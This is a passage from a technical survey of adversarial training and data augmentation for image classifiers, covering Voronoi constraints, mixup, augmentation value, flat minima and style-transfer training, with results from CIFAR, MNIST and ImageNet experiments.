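*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) follows the nearest-neighbour rule and replaces the ball around each training example with its Voronoi cell, the set of all inputs closer to it than to any other example. When examples cover the surface densely, these cells extend far out perpendicular to it, where balls leave most of the tube empty. The cells also fill the whole space without overlapping, and they are narrower where another class is near. The trainer no longer has to choose a perturbation budget.

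During training, the attack starts at the example and takes small steps that increase the loss. It stops when the next step would bring the input closer to an example of another class than to the starting example. Checking every example would be slow, so the program checks only the ten nearest from each other class. It ignores neighbours of the same class, since crossing into their cells doesn't change the label.

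Each model's score was its accuracy averaged over all attack sizes up to a maximum. On the two planes, Voronoi training scored 0.99 against 0.94 for standard adversarial training at codimension 10, and 0.92 against 0.87 at codimension 500. On MNIST, the Voronoi-trained model scored 0.81 and the standard adversarially trained model 0.67. At attack size 0.4, the Voronoi-trained model kept 76.3% accuracy, while the standard model, trained for size 0.3, kept 2.6%. Retraining the standard model at size 0.4 for longer raised its score to 0.76, so part of the Voronoi model's advantage came from the standard model's smaller training attacks.

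On CIFAR-10 both methods scored 0.29, and the Voronoi model had lower clean accuracy. One plausible reason is that pixel distance, though a decent guide to which digit an image shows, is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so the nearest-neighbour rule that defines the cells gives many inputs the wrong label. The measurements also relied on two attacks that follow the model's gradients, which overestimate robustness when those gradients are uninformative.

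### Norms and model size

The shape of the neighbourhood causes another problem that more data can't solve. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) considered two classes on concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. Under the Euclidean norm, the most robust boundary lies halfway between the spheres. Under the maximum norm, it lies much closer to the inner sphere in places, at a distance that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. With radii 1 and 3, their formula gives a Euclidean distance of 0.26 from the inner sphere in 100 dimensions and 0.05 in 3,072, compared with 1 for the halfway boundary. A classifier that is as robust as possible to small changes in every pixel can therefore be very vulnerable to small Euclidean perturbations, even if training worked exactly as intended.

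Covering more of the space can also take a larger network. ReLU networks have decision boundaries made of flat pieces. Separating two circles with radii 1 and 3 takes at least 3 straight segments. With a budget of 0.5, the boundary must stay at least 0.5 away from both circles, which takes at least 4 segments. A budget of 0.9 takes 8, and 0.99 takes 23. In high dimensions, the number of pieces needed grows exponentially with $d$ as the budget approaches half the distance between the classes.

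### How many copies a margin needs

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that training produces a model that labels every point in each ball correctly. Ordinary augmentation adds only a finite number of copies. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) asked how many copies are needed to guarantee a margin, the minimum distance between the training examples and the boundary. They considered every linear separator that fits the augmented data, and every nonlinear model that fits it and gives one label to all points within a small cluster's convex hull. They proved lower bounds on the number of copies needed for any margin, and showed that common augmentation methods may produce a substantial margin only after adding exponentially many.

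The linear case gives some intuition for this. A linear separator in $d$ dimensions that classifies all the copies of an example correctly also classifies every point between them correctly. To guarantee a margin around the example, the copies must therefore surround it, which takes at least $d + 1$ of them.

Adding random noise to copies of the examples is a very inefficient way to guarantee a margin. Suppose each copy lies at distance 1 from an example in 3,072 dimensions, in a random direction. To guarantee a margin of 0.1, every direction needs at least one copy that extends 0.1 or more along it. The chance that a random copy does so for a given direction is roughly 1 in 70 million. In two dimensions, a handful of copies would be enough.

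Noise augmentation may still help, because the theorem covers the worst model that fits the copies, including one whose boundary passes just beside an example in a direction where no copy was sampled. Real training algorithms don't choose among the fitting models at random. With a linear model, for instance, the ridge penalty that comes from average-case noise favours boundaries with a large margin.

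### Behaviour outside the balls

How much Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's result matters in practice also depends on what the classifier does outside the balls. They write that if a method "behaves arbitrarily outside" the balls, adversarial examples will still exist and will probably be easy to find. This follows from the geometry. Much of the gap between their theorems for nearest neighbours and adversarial training comes from a difference in assumptions. The nearest-neighbour theorem specifies the classifier's answer at every point in space, while the adversarial training theorem specifies it only inside the balls.

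A trained network isn't free in this sense, because its parameters are shared across the whole input space and changing its answer in one place tends to change it nearby. The pair's own experiments provide some evidence of this. On the two planes at codimension 500, the balls fill well under 1% of the tube, and every test point sits at the edge of them. If the network's answers beyond the balls were as bad as the theorem allows, an attacker would succeed with almost any step, and the averaged accuracy would be close to zero. Standard adversarial training reached an averaged accuracy of 0.87. Even if the attacks missed some errors, the network must have given the correct label well beyond the neighbourhoods used in training.

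Results on MNIST support the same conclusion. Almost any two handwritten digits differ by more than 0.3 in at least one pixel, so a test digit nearly always lies outside every training ball of radius 0.3 under the maximum norm. A network adversarially trained with that radius still kept 88.79% accuracy on test digits under the strongest attack that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite, which had a budget of 0.3, so its reliability extended beyond the training balls.

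Its drop to 2.6% at a budget of 0.4 shows that such an extension can also end abruptly. Neither the volume bound nor the sample-size gap predicts where it ends, because both describe only what correctness inside the balls guarantees on its own. Finding that point requires measuring the covered region of trained networks.

The results also depend on assumptions about the data. The exponential sample-size gap comes from a case with two flat, parallel surfaces, and it grows with $k$, the number of underlying dimensions in the data. The ball-trained model needs at least twice as many examples when $k$ is 2 and at least 1,024 times as many when $k$ is 20, and $k$ is uncertain for photographs. The theory also assumes that the classes are fully separate and that the label of every point in the tube is certain. Finally, the advantage of nearest neighbours requires examples dense enough to cover the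 surface. The two planes met this condition by construction, but CIFAR-10, where Voronoi training only tied, may well not.

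## Training experiments with transformed and mixed examples

The theorems give conditions under which training on a neighbourhood should improve generalisation, but most are too loose to predict how much it will help on real images. Researchers therefore measure the gain by training the same network with and without altered copies of the examples. Most of the experiments in this section use the average-case objective.

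### Standard augmentation policies

An augmentation policy is a rule for altering an image at random. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) lists typical settings for 32-by-32-pixel photographs. A horizontal flip mirrors the image half the time. A random crop adds a black border four pixels wide and cuts out a 32-by-32 window at a random position, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. Colour jitter rescales brightness, contrast and hue by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5.

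These neighbourhoods differ greatly in size. The cropping window has nine horizontal and nine vertical positions, so crops and flips together produce 162 versions of an image. A standard run by Geiping and colleagues uses each of 48,000 images 160 times, and so includes about 102 of the 162 versions on average. Colour jitter varies continuously, so it practically never produces the same copy twice.

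Stronger policies combine many transformations. Early ones, such as AutoAugment, came from automated searches for good combinations, which could take thousands of GPU hours. RandAugment avoids most of this search by picking a set number of transformations at random from a list and applying them all at the same strength, leaving only two numbers to tune. TrivialAugment has nothing to tune. It picks one transformation at random from a table of 14 and applies it at a random strength, and trainers usually add flips and crops.

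### Mixup

Standard policies rely on someone knowing which changes preserve the label. Mixup, introduced by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, doesn't. The program picks two training examples at random and blends both the inputs and the labels:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

If $x_i$ shows a cat, $x_j$ shows a dog and $\lambda = 0.7$, each pixel in the new image is 0.7 times the cat image's value plus 0.3 times the dog image's, and the label is 70% cat and 30% dog. Mixup draws $\lambda$ from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ makes most blends close to one of the originals, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero, mixup becomes empirical risk minimisation.

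Mixup blends the labels of two images as well as the images themselves, but it has an equivalent form in which every blend in an example's neighbourhood keeps that example's label. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* that the mixup loss equals the loss from giving each blend the unmixed label of one of its two images, provided that image's share is drawn from Beta$(\alpha+1,\alpha)$. The losses are equal because cross-entropy is linear in the label weights. With $\alpha = 1$, an example's own share averages two thirds across its neighbourhood, and the other image has the larger share in a quarter of the blends. Neighbourhoods of different classes therefore overlap and carry conflicting labels, and the loss there is lowest when the network divides its probability between the two classes in proportion to their shares.

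Mixup improved accuracy in most of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues ran. Their datasets included ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and Google commands, which has 65,000 one-second recordings of 30 spoken words.

| Error rate | Standard training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 19.4% | 17.5% |
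| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 90 passes | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 200 passes | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101, 200 passes | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| Google commands, LeNet | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Google commands, VGG-11 | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The ImageNet networks were already trained with crops and flips, so mixup's gains there come on top of standard augmentation. Mixup helped most with larger networks and longer training. It made LeNet, a small network, worse, and on ImageNet a large $\alpha$ made networks underfit.

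Mixup also made it harder for networks to memorise wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Standard training learned nearly all of the random labels and had a test error of 44.6%. With mixup at $\alpha = 32$, the network fitted about 14% of the random labels, and its test error was 12.7%.

Their ablation experiments, which change one ingredient at a time, help show which part of mixup matters. On CIFAR-10, at the better of two weight-decay settings, standard training had an error of 5.18% and mixup 4.24%. Blending only images of the same class gave 5.23%. Blending images of any class but keeping only the label of the image with the larger share gave 5.17%. Adding Gaussian noise gave 5.04% at best. Mixing each image with one of its 200 nearest neighbours, labels included, gave 4.98%. Blending within a class therefore did not reduce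 the error here, and most of the gain required both distant pairs and blended labels.

### Why mixup helps

Zhang and colleagues argue that mixup encourages a network's output to change linearly between training examples, which reduces erratic behaviour there. They tested networks on blends of random pairs of training images and counted a miss when the prediction matched neither image's class. The network trained with mixup had fewer misses, and its output was less sensitive to small changes in the input. These results show that mixup had the intended effect between training examples, but not that this effect caused the gain in accuracy, because the test images were not blends.

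Li and colleagues mathematically analyse a simplified setting in which each class has two distinguishing features, like the nose and tail of an aircraft, and either is enough to identify the class. Most images show both features, but a small fraction show mainly one. Without augmentation, a three-layer network learns only one feature per class, because that feature already fits nearly all the training images. Its random initial weights determine which feature it learns. The network then misclassifies about half of the images that show mainly one feature. Crops and masks hide a feature in some training images, so the network has to learn both.

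Their explanation of mixup is different. In the simplified world, the features of an image's true class have a strength of at least 1, and stray features of other classes a strength of at most 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.6. Blending weakens the true features by up to $C_2$ and strengthens the stray ones by up to $C_3$, so the gap can shrink to $0.6 - C_2 - C_3$. To fit these harder images, the network must respond more strongly to the true features, by a factor of at least

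$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 - C_2 - C_3}.$$

The factor is 3 when $C_2 = C_3 = 0.2$. By the theorem, mixup raises accuracy on test images with noisier backgrounds and leaves it unchanged on test images like those in training.

That conclusion doesn't match the team's own experiments on ordinary test images from CIFAR-100:

| Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 63.69% | 73.75% |
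| Colour jitter | 64.20% | 74.34% |
| Random crops | 69.27% | 77.83% |
| Mixup | 67.41% | 75.55% |
| Random crops and mixup | 71.39% | 79.59% |
| CutMix | 71.53% | 79.24% |

Mixup raised ordinary accuracy by 3.7 points for one network and 1.8 for the other. These gains fit the theory only if real test images resemble its noisier ones, which the experiments didn't check. The theory's prediction that hiding features and mixing them should complement each other has better support. CutMix, which does both by pasting a rectangle from one image into another and blending the labels, beat crops and mixup used separately.

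Some evidence suggests that a network can also benefit from mixing without training on blended inputs. El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *Mixup Regularization*, present mixup as vicinal risk minimisation and propose a variant. In its basic form, the variant feeds the two original inputs to the network separately and blends the predictions. On tabular and time-series data, they report that their variants matched or beat ordinary mixup in calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its results. Training in the space between examples may therefore be only part of mixup's benefit, although calibration is different from accuracy.

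### Affinity and diversity

Designers of augmentations long followed one of two rules of thumb, either keeping the copies realistic or making them as varied as possible. *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation* (Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to measure each of these properties.

Affinity measures how much an augmentation moves images away from what an ordinary network can handle. A network trains on unaltered images and then classifies two versions of a validation set, one unaltered and one with the augmentation applied once to each image:

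$$\text{affinity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on augmented validation images}}{\text{accuracy on unaltered validation images}}.$$

If the network scores 90% on the originals and 72% on the copies, affinity is 0.8. Affinity is unaffected by changes that are irrelevant to the task. In a toy problem with two Gaussian classes, shifting the data parallel to the decision boundary left affinity unchanged, even though the shift was large by a standard statistical measure of distance.

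Diversity measures how hard the augmented data are to fit. It is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation, divided by the final training loss of the same network trained without it.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues computed affinity and diversity for more than 200 augmentations on each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Neither measure predicted accuracy well alone. Several successful augmentations had low affinity. For example, rotating half of the images by 45 degrees gave an affinity below 0.83 but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than two points. Accuracy generally rose with affinity at a given diversity, and with diversity at a given affinity. When they varied the share of images rotated by 60 degrees from 10% to 90%, accuracy peaked at intermediate values of both measures.

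When pairs of augmentations were compared, the more accurate one had higher affinity, higher diversity or both in 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet. This result is weaker than the percentages suggest, because if one augmentation has higher affinity and the other has higher diversity, the pair passes whichever is more accurate. *DivAug* (2021) found some trade-off between affinity and diversity, so many pairs probably pass automatically. The measures are good at ruling out an augmentation that is worse on both, but they don't show how much affinity is worth giving up for more diversity. *DivAug* suggests that there is a best balance between the two and leaves finding it to future work.

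Diversity is also impractical for predicting accuracy, because measuring it takes a full training run, which would reveal the accuracy anyway. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that the training loss after ten passes through the data was a good substitute for diversity.

### How many images an augmentation is worth

Geiping and colleagues asked how much more real data would produce the same gain as an augmentation. They used CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, which had 193,523 training images after they removed duplicates and all CIFAR-10 images. They trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of 1,000 to 192,000 images, both without augmentation and with each augmentation. Every run had 60,000 training steps, so models with more data did not train for longer.

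Accuracy followed a curve of the form $f(x) = ax^{-c} + b$, where $x$ is the number of real images. With one curve for unaugmented training, $f_{\text{ref}}$, and another for an augmentation, $f_{\text{aug}}$, the number of extra images that the augmentation is worth is

$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x.$$

The inverse of the function from training-set size to accuracy gives the number of real images needed to reach a given accuracy without augmentation. If a network trained on 50,000 augmented images is as accurate as one trained on 150,000 plain images, the augmentation is worth 100,000 additional images, which was the peak for TrivialAugment.

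TrivialAugment's advantage then shrank quickly as the real dataset grew. Horizontal flips helped much less than TrivialAugment on small datasets, but their benefit lasted longer, up to about 350,000 real images on the fitted curves. That figure is an extrapolation, since the experiment had fewer than 200,000. Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity and consistency. TrivialAugment produces many new images, but some are unlike anything in the test set, while mirrored photographs are nearly always plausible. The same trade-off appeared in the earlier example of averaging over a wrong symmetry.

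In a second set of runs, Geiping and colleagues separated the harm of unrealistic copies from the benefit of having many copies. They replaced each of 48,000 images with a fixed number of copies, made once before training, and compared this with drawing fresh copies throughout training. The table gives the effective dataset size as a multiple of 48,000.

| Augmentation | 1 fixed copy | 4 fixed copies | Fresh copies |
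|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 0.99 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Random crops | 0.98 | 2.36 | 2.59 |
| Flips and crops | 0.99 | 2.94 | 3.79 |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops | 0.70 | 1.98 | 4.00 |
| Colour jitter | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Replacing each original with a single TrivialAugment copy reduced the dataset's effective size by 30%. Four copies raised it to almost twice the original size, and fresh copies raised it to four times, the largest gain measurable against the unaugmented runs. Blur and colour jitter did not help at any number of copies.

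The 4.00 in the table corresponds to 144,000 extra images, well above the 100,000 from the fitted curves at nearly the same dataset size. The table uses straight-line interpolation between measured accuracies instead of a power law. The unaugmented curve is fairly flat at this size, so a small change in accuracy means a large change in the number of images, and the figure of 100,000 is better read as a rough magnitude.

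The value of an augmentation also depends on the dataset and the network. On MNIST, training on 48,000 digits with fresh horizontal flips worked about as well as training on 19,000 without them, presumably because most mirrored digits are not valid digits. Wider networks gained more from TrivialAugment than narrow ones. ConvMixer, a fairly general design, also gained more from it than a Swin Transformer, which has many features built specifically for vision.

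### Coverage, invariance and regularisation

These gains have at least three possible explanations. Under the coverage explanation, the copies resemble test images that the training set lacks, so they act much like additional data. Under the invariance explanation, the network learns from the copies to ignore a certain change, and it also ignores that change in new images. Under the regularisation explanation, the random variation leads the optimisation to solutions that generalise better, even if the copies look like nothing in the test set.

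Geiping and colleagues tested the invariance explanation with three kinds of network that ignore horizontal flips by construction. One averages its predictions for an image and its mirror image, during both training and testing. Another uses a fixed rule to choose one of the two versions before the image enters the network. The third restricts its filters so that they respect the symmetry. All three were more accurate than a standard network trained without augmentation. On small and medium datasets, however, a standard network trained with random flips was more accurate than any of them, and they caught up only as the dataset grew.

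Random flips worked better here than building the invariance into the network, which suggests that they provide something more than invariance when data are limited. If invariance were the only benefit, building it in exactly should work at least as well. In the linear analysis by Yang and colleagues, enforcing strict consistency did beat training on transformed copies. The comparison here is imperfect, because changing a network's construction can also make it easier or harder to train.

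In the next experiment, Geiping and colleagues made ten classes, each containing only rotations of one photograph from a different CIFAR-10 class. The network trained on some rotations and had to recognise others. They then added horizontal flips or random crops to the training data. Neither could occur in the test data, because no rotation can reproduce them. Both improved accuracy, and crops improved it greatly. Crops were also especially useful when the test images were rotations of CIFAR-10 photographs that the network had never seen.

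This rules out the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which a copy helps only by standing in for a possible test image. A looser version, in which tolerance to one transformation carries over to another, is still possible. Rotating a 32-pixel image by 10 degrees moves the parts near its edge by almost three pixels, so a network that tolerates four-pixel shifts may also tolerate small rotations. The experiment can't distinguish such transfer from a general regularising effect, and a training set built from ten photographs is far from ordinary practice.

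### Gradient noise and flatness

Each training step uses a small random batch, so the gradient, which sets the direction of the step, varies from batch to batch. Many researchers associate this noise with flat minima, where the loss stays low when the parameters change a little, and flat minima with better generalisation.

Geiping and colleagues measured gradient noise and the flatness of minima on CIFAR-10. To measure noise, they paused training every ten epochs (passes through the data) and computed the standard deviation of the gradient over random batches of 128 images. To measure flatness, they moved the trained parameters in random directions and recorded how far they could go before the loss on unaltered images reached 1.0, with a larger distance meaning a flatter minimum. The training runs differed only in how they sampled altered copies of each image. A run drew fresh copies each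 time, reused a fixed set of four per image, or put all four fixed copies of an image in the same batch.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Gradient noise at the end | Flatness |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Flips and crops, fresh copies | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| Flips and crops, four fixed copies | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Flips and crops, four fixed copies in one batch | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops, fresh copies | 31.3 | 20.1 |
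| TrivialAugment, flips and crops, four fixed copies | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops, four fixed copies in one batch | 14.1 | 10.4 |

For each policy, noisier gradients went with flatter minima. Switching between fresh and fixed copies also changes how many distinct images the network sees, but that can't fully explain the result. The two rows with fixed copies use the same images and differ only in how the program groups them, and flatness still changed. The way the program samples a neighbourhood therefore affects the solution even when the images are the same.

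Flatness can't account for the whole gain in accuracy, though. Four fixed copies with flips and crops left the CIFAR-10 network slightly less flat than no augmentation, yet on CINIC-10 the same recipe was as useful as training on nearly three times as much data. Augmentation also barely changed the flatness of a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, which was 7.78 without augmentation and 7.79 with fresh flips and crops. Networks trained with TrivialAugment were flat at every dataset size, and their flatness did not track the number of images that the augmentation was worth. Geiping and colleagues suggest that these networks may be "artificially" flat.

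### A theory of augmentation and flat minima

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) connects neighbourhoods in input space to flatness mathematically. A small change to an input can have the same effect on the output as a small change to the parameters. For example, the linear model $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with $w = (3,4)$ and $x = (2,1)$ outputs 10. Moving $x$ by 0.1 in the direction of $w$ raises the output to 10.5, and so does moving $w$ by about 0.22 in the direction of $x$. So if the loss stays low for every input within 0.1 of $x$, it also stays low for every change to $w$ of length up to 0.22. Yoo and Yoon extend this to networks, using the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs and the parameters to convert one distance into the other.

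One paper concludes that an augmentation leads to flatter minima if it can produce every point in some small ball around the original image, and that flatter minima give a tighter bound on the error under distribution shift.

Each step of the argument has a weakness. The guaranteed flat region shrinks when the output responds weakly to the input, and training on copies tends to weaken that response. The theorem on flatness compares the sharpest network that fits the augmented data perfectly with the sharpest that fits the originals. Any network that fits every point in the balls also fits their centres, so the first group of networks is a subset of the second. If flatness is measured on the original images, the sharpest network in the first group can't be sharper than the sharpest in the second, whatever the geometry. The theorem also doesn't determine which network training will find. The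 final bound includes a term that grows with the number of parameters. For 2 million parameters and 50,000 independent images, that term exceeds 5 even if the parameter space is only twice as wide as the flat region, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

Yoo and Yoon measured how often five augmentations produce copies close to the original image, then trained networks with each. On CIFAR-100, 9.9% of copies from AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, were within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of the original. The proportion was 3.8% for RandAugment and 0.1% for PixMix, which blends in other pictures. DeepAugment, which alters images with image-to-image networks, and StyleAug, which uses style transfer, produced almost no copies that close. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix led to flatter minima than standard training by all three flatness measures, while StyleAug led to sharper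 minima by two of them.

DeepAugment is the most informative case. On ImageNet, its copies fell near the originals about as often as AugMix's did, and it gave flatter minima and lower error on corrupted images than standard training. On CIFAR-100, where its copies fell far from the originals, error on corrupted images rose. However, the flatness measures gave conflicting results for that network, and by one measure it was the flattest of all.

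On CIFAR-100, PixMix produced about one-eightieth as many copies within a distance of 0.5 as AugMix, but its networks were flatter on every measure and made fewer errors on corrupted images. The evidence therefore does not show that more nearby copies are better. The study also concerns distribution shift rather than clean accuracy, and its theory excludes mixup because mixup changes the labels, so it does not explain the gains on ordinary test images that Zhang and Li's teams found.

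### Accuracy and the covered region

A controlled comparison changes one thing, such as the augmentation policy, and keeps the network, the data and the number of training steps the same. It can show that the policy caused a gain in accuracy on a particular test set, but not that the network now gives the right label throughout the prescribed neighbourhood of each example, because a test set contains only a few inputs from the space around any example. Average accuracy can also hide drops in accuracy that strong crops cause on particular classes.

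Augmentation's equivalence to extra real images is similarly limited, because it depends on the test set. At 48,000 training images, flips and crops were worth 3.79 times the data on CINIC-10 test images, 1.94 times on the closely related CIFAR-10 and 0.25 times on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. These multiples would be about equal if augmentation filled in the same parts of input space as new photographs. So a network trained with augmentation and one trained on more real images can have the same accuracy on one test set but perform quite differently on another.

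Affinity and diversity come somewhat closer to measuring coverage. Affinity measures how often a network trained without augmentation is right on altered images, so a value near 1 means that its correct predictions extend to most of the copies. High diversity means that a network trained on the copies still has a relatively high loss on them at the end of training. Some useful policies have high diversity, so training on a neighbourhood can help even when the network never fits it completely. Both are averages over random copies, so they do not show how the network performs at the worst point in the neighbourhood.

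Mixup can improve accuracy without making a network robust to adversarial perturbation. On ImageNet, it cut a ResNet-101's error on ordinary photographs from 22.0% to 20.8%. Zhang and colleagues then attacked a mixup-trained ResNet-101 and a standard one, changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels. A single-step attack raised the error to 90.7% for the standard network and 75.2% for the mixup network. A ten-step attack raised it to 99.9% and 99.6%, so a barely visible change could still make the mixup network misclassify nearly every photograph.

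## Training experiments with style transfer and generated variants

Crops and blends follow fixed formulas. A second neural network can make more elaborate variants by restyling an image, altering it or generating a new one of the same class. These variants can differ from the original in nearly every pixel and still show the same kind of object. But the network may depict the object incorrectly. It may also introduce information from data that the classifier was not trained on, which makes any gain harder to interpret.

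### How style transfer works

Style transfer repaints a content image in the look of a style image. *Style Augmentation* (Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard approach, which measures content and style with a network already trained to classify photographs. Each layer of this network produces feature maps, grids of numbers that show how strongly a learned pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, appears at each position.

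The content loss compares the new image $x$ with the content image $c$ position by position, using the feature maps $f_i$ of the high layers. The style loss compares $x$ with the style image $s$ through Gram matrices, written $\mathcal{G}$. Each entry of a Gram matrix multiplies two feature maps position by position and adds up the products. With $n_i$ as the number of values in layer $i$ and $\lambda$ as the weight on style, the program looks for the image that minimises

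$$\sum_{i \in \text{content}} \frac{1}{n_i}\|f_i(x) - f_i(c)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{style}} \frac{1}{n_i}\|\mathcal{G}[f_i(x)] - \mathcal{G}[f_i(s)]\|^2.$$

The style loss compares sums over positions, so it ignores layout. Suppose one feature map has the values (1, 0, 2, 0) at four positions and another has (0, 1, 2, 0). The product of the two maps sums to 4, and each map multiplied by itself sums to 5. Reversing the order of the positions in both maps leaves all three sums unchanged, so the style loss between the original and reversed versions is zero. The squared differences between the two versions add up to 12, so the content loss is greater than zero. An image can therefore take on the texture of elephant skin while keeping the outline of a cat.

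Adjusting the pixels of every image step by step is slow. Later networks repaint an image in a single pass by resetting the mean and standard deviation of each feature map. If a feature map has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the style calls for $\beta$ and $\gamma$ instead, each value $h$ becomes

$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

For example, a value of 6 in a map with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 lies one standard deviation above the mean. If the style has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the value becomes 1.5, which is still one standard deviation above the mean. The rescaling preserves the image's layout and its pattern of strong and weak responses.

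These copies form a neighbourhood defined by meaning instead of pixel distance. Repainting that changes every value in a 32-by-32 colour image by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 16.6. In practice, meaning is whatever the high layers of the photograph classifier preserve. Jackson and colleagues therefore interpret the method as a way to transfer that classifier's invariances to the new network.

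### Stylized-ImageNet

Style transfer became prominent as a training method through a dispute about how networks recognise objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 cue-conflict images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Four networks and ten people assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

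Geirhos and colleagues then built Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph once in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. They had made the cue-conflict test images with a different style-transfer method, so a network couldn't do well on the test just by adapting to one method's quirks.

Repainting the images removed most of their useful texture. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had a top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right class was among its five best guesses) of 70.0% on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised images. The accuracy of an unrestricted ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. When trained on photographs, the ResNet-50 reached only 16.4% on stylised images, but when trained on stylised images it reached 82.6% on photographs. Training on stylised images also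 raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%.

Stylised images alone were a poor substitute for photographs for training, as the top-1 accuracies below show. Detection scores, out of 100, measure how well each network locates and names objects when used as part of an object detector.

| ResNet-50 trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Detection, Pascal VOC | Detection, MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 70.7 | 52.3 |
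| Stylised images | 60.18% | 70.6 | 51.9 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 53.8 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.72% | 75.1 | 55.2 |

Adding the stylised copies to the photographs lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Accuracy rose 0.6 points above the baseline only after a further round of training on photographs, so the comparison is not fully controlled. The detection gains were larger and appeared without the extra round.

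The clearest benefit was on corrupted images. Joint training lowered the overall error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, although the training data included none of the benchmark's corruptions. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, and results improved strongly on 13 of them. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gain to the network's reliance on shape, since noise and weather distort local texture more than outlines.

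### Shape bias and robustness

Stylisation makes texture uninformative, but it also greatly increases the variety of the training images, and either change could explain the robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, used edge maps to separate these effects. Edge maps are outline drawings that a program extracts from photographs, and they keep shape and remove texture without adding variety of style.

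The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on 20 ImageNet classes. The baseline trained only on photographs. Each of the other networks trained first on altered images, then on altered images and photographs together. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table shows how each network classified 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from those classifications, and the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions.

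| Altered images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

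In experiments by Mummadi and colleagues, training on edge maps more than tripled a network's shape bias but slightly lowered its accuracy on corrupted images. Every network trained on stylised images was more accurate on corrupted images than the two that weren't, and the most robust network had a lower shape bias than four of the others. Borrowing styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as borrowing them from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues attribute the robustness to strong variation that stays close to natural images, and treat shape bias as a by-product. They measure shape bias by counting shape answers instead of taking the ratio, which puts the edge-map network ahead of the one trained on stylised photographs, but their conclusion holds under either measure.

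Another of their experiments suggests that the photograph-trained network already had useful features but gave them little weight. They retrained only the shift and scale parameters of its normalisation layers on blurred images, and its accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The experiment helps explain the network's weakness but is not a defence against blur, because the network was trained on the corruption used to test it.

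Later results also weigh against a simple causal link between shape bias and robustness. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that as shape bias rises, robustness to style changes usually improves but robustness to noise gets worse. Raising shape bias is therefore a poor goal in itself.

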